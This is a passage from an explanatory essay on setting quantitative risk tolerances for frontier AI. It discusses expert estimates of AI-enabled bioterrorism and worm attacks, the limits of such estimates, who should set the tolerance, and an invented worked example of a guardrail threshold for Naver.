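Biological attacks are harder still to estimate. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers the chance that an individual or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. His AI scenario supposes that models enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also help attackers produce satisfactory plans. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his work and gave their own figures:

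| | Yearly chance without the AI help | Yearly chance with it, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| His 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Reviewers' median | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' 90% range | 0.01% to 1% | 0.1% to 3.3% |

With a tolerance of 0.01% per year, safeguards would have to remove 98.8% of the increase in Righetti's central estimates and 98% of the increase in the reviewers'. The central estimates agree well, but the top of Righetti's range with AI is more than 80 times the bottom. The reviewers had also read his report before answering, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

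Righetti values the increase, about 12,000 expected deaths per year, at roughly $100 billion, and concludes that it would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That comparison mixes two quantities, because OpenAI's figure describes how bad the harm is if it happens, while Righetti's is an average over many possible years, most of them without an epidemic.

For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and forecasters in each round. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the most powerful kind of attack software, which spreads between computers without anyone clicking on anything. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

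### Estimates without an accident record

The main objection to all these figures is that nobody can check them against past catastrophes. Cybersecurity experts can at least consult decades of reports on break-ins and software flaws. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that no similar record exists for biological attacks, so experts have to reason about events that have never happened. SaferAI acknowledges it has not yet tested even its cyber models against real incidents.

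SaferAI replies that nuclear engineers faced much the same problem. The first systematic estimate of reactor risk, published by the American regulator in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that minor faults contributed more to the risk of an accident than the spectacular failures regulators had focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with such faults. Although the estimate's totals were doubtful, it was useful because engineers had to write down their assumptions.

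The comparison has limits because attackers and victims, unlike pumps and valves, can change their behaviour. A critic replying to SaferAI's post argued that if attacks became very profitable, their number could rise sharply, while victims who were losing too much money would improve their defences. A risk model that multiplies fixed inputs leaves out both effects. The critic would rather show experts everything known about an AI model and ask them to estimate the total yearly damage directly.

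Halstead and Righetti used both a risk model and direct questions. The model implied that the first major worm would add roughly $1–10 billion to expected damage per year, and answers to the direct questions suggested that the risk would rise about three to five times. Using two methods is a useful check, though the same people's beliefs influenced both. A company that wants outsiders to find its mistakes still needs to give the separate steps of its estimate, because a single total doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

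### Shared mistakes and false precision

Averaging many estimates cancels out errors only if the experts make different ones. Experts who read the same papers, use the same test scores and discuss their answers will share some mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, a panel of nine is equivalent to only 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent experts, and even a panel of a thousand is equivalent to slightly less than two.

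The malware study is a small example, since each of its two groups converged on its own explanation. Simulated experts are probably worse in this respect, because a single language model generates all their answers, and Murray and colleagues found that those answers varied less than people's. Finding more human experts is also difficult. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few experts understand both AI development and the fields where AI could cause harm.

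A panel can also collectively misjudge the speed of progress. The median expert in Halstead and Righetti's survey expected AI to give hackers that ability in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos in 2026, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates appeared conservative. A company that scheduled its safeguards by such forecasts could have them ready years too late.

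Another objection is that a figure such as 97.5% looks much more exact than the guesses behind it. Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat their results as order-of-magnitude estimates. By that standard, the company in the invented example knows only that its safeguards must remove between 75% and 99.75% of the increase.

Describing the risk in words instead of numbers would hide this uncertainty without reducing it. An executive who calls the risk "acceptable" is also assuming some number of attempts, but nobody else can see that assumption. It would be better for a company to publish the whole range and decide beforehand which estimate to use. A cautious company could plan for 20 attempts per year and require 99.75%. If it used the middle estimate, it would have to admit that the true risk could easily be ten times its tolerance.

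With errors this large, Koessler and colleagues are right that estimates alone shouldn't decide whether a company releases a model. If a company could release any model with an estimated increase below 0.0001, its staff could get approval by assuming 0.02 attempts per year, and nobody could prove them wrong. The estimates are more useful for choosing a capability cut-off in advance.

### Who may set the tolerance

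Experts can estimate how likely an attack is, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. agree that regulators should make that decision. Campos et al. add that the process should be democratically legitimate, and that until regulators decide, companies should publish their own tolerances and consult the public about them. A company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, so publishing the figure would only make that decision visible.

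Regulators have three main ways to choose a figure for acceptable risk. They can copy another industry's figure, weigh risks against benefits, or look at the risks people already accept, such as driving. Most have copied another industry, according to Koessler and colleagues. Maritime regulators weighed risks against benefits, which they measured by revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because a scientific discovery made with a model may be worth far more than the developer earns from it.

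California's law on frontier models specifies only one part of a risk tolerance, the size of the harm. A national or state regulator also can't represent everyone at risk, because an epidemic that began with one company's model could kill people in countries that had no part in choosing the limit.

### Rewriting Naver's line between "low" and "high"

Naver's 2024 matrix, since replaced, gave assessors no definite threshold for telling a low need for guardrails from a high one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for thresholds that several evaluators would agree on.

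For the rewritten version, suppose Naver will accept an increase of 0.0001 successful biological or chemical attacks per year from any one system. An expert panel estimates two attempts per year, each with a 0.1% chance of success without the system. Naver can therefore accept a rise of 0.0001 ÷ 2 = 0.005 percentage points in the chance of success, to 0.105%. The panel then estimates the chance of success at several scores on a test of 400 laboratory tasks. All of these figures are invented:

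| System's score | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attacks added per year | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0 | None |
| 20% | 0.105% | 0.0001 | None |
| 30% | 0.12% | 0.0004 | 75% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 0.002 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.004 | 97.5% |

The added risk reaches the tolerance at a score of 20%. Naver subtracts five points in case users later find better tools and prompts, which leaves 15%. The threshold then reads:

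A system's need for guardrails is high if the upper end of the 95% interval for its score is 15% or more when all its guardrails are switched off. Otherwise, its need is low.

Someone had to supply all of the following to replace two words:

| Decision | Invented answer | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts | A biological or chemical attack that kills at least 1,000 people | Values |
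| How much added risk is acceptable | 0.0001 attacks per year | Values |
| What the limit covers | One system, with victims anywhere in the world | Values |
| What to compare the system with | Tools available on 1 January 2024 | Values and practicality |
| Attempts per year | 2 | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success without the system | 0.1% | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success at each score | The figures in the previous table | Expert estimate |
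| Whose estimate to use if experts disagree | The panel's median | How cautious Naver wants to be |
| How to test | 400 tasks, ten attempts at each, listed tools, guardrails off | Technical judgement |
| How to allow for chance | Use the upper end of the 95% interval | How cautious Naver wants to be |
| Margin for later improvement | Five percentage points | Past experience |
| When to test again | Every three months | Technical judgement |
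| Who gives the verdict | A safety committee separate from the product team | Company policy |
| When a "high" system may be released | When outside testers confirm that its safeguards remove the required share | The tolerance and the panel's estimates |

Assessors only have to measure the system's score, so two assessors with the same test records would reach the same verdict. The rule also specifies whether to judge a system before or after engineers add guardrails. A system that scores 40% has a high need for guardrails however good they are, but Naver can release it once the guardrails stop at least 95% of determined attackers from getting its help.

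People could still reasonably dispute most of the table. If the panel had estimated 0.2 attempts per year, the acceptable chance of success would be 0.15%, and the cut-off before the margin would be a score of about 34%. With 20 attempts per year, the cut-off would be about 11%. A hundredfold difference in estimated attempts therefore changes the cut-off only about threefold, because in this example the danger rises steeply once scores pass 30%. If the danger rose more gradually, the cut-off would change much more.

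The assessors who disagreed about the HyperCLOVA X chatbot could now settle the matter by testing it. They could also distinguish it from the general-purpose model that knows biochemistry, even though the two look the same on a product plan. But the protein tool can't follow written laboratory tasks, so Naver would need a second test for toxin design, with its own panel and table of estimates. Both dangers would have to fit within the same tolerance, so if Naver gave half of it to each, the cut-off for the laboratory test would fall from 15% to 10%.
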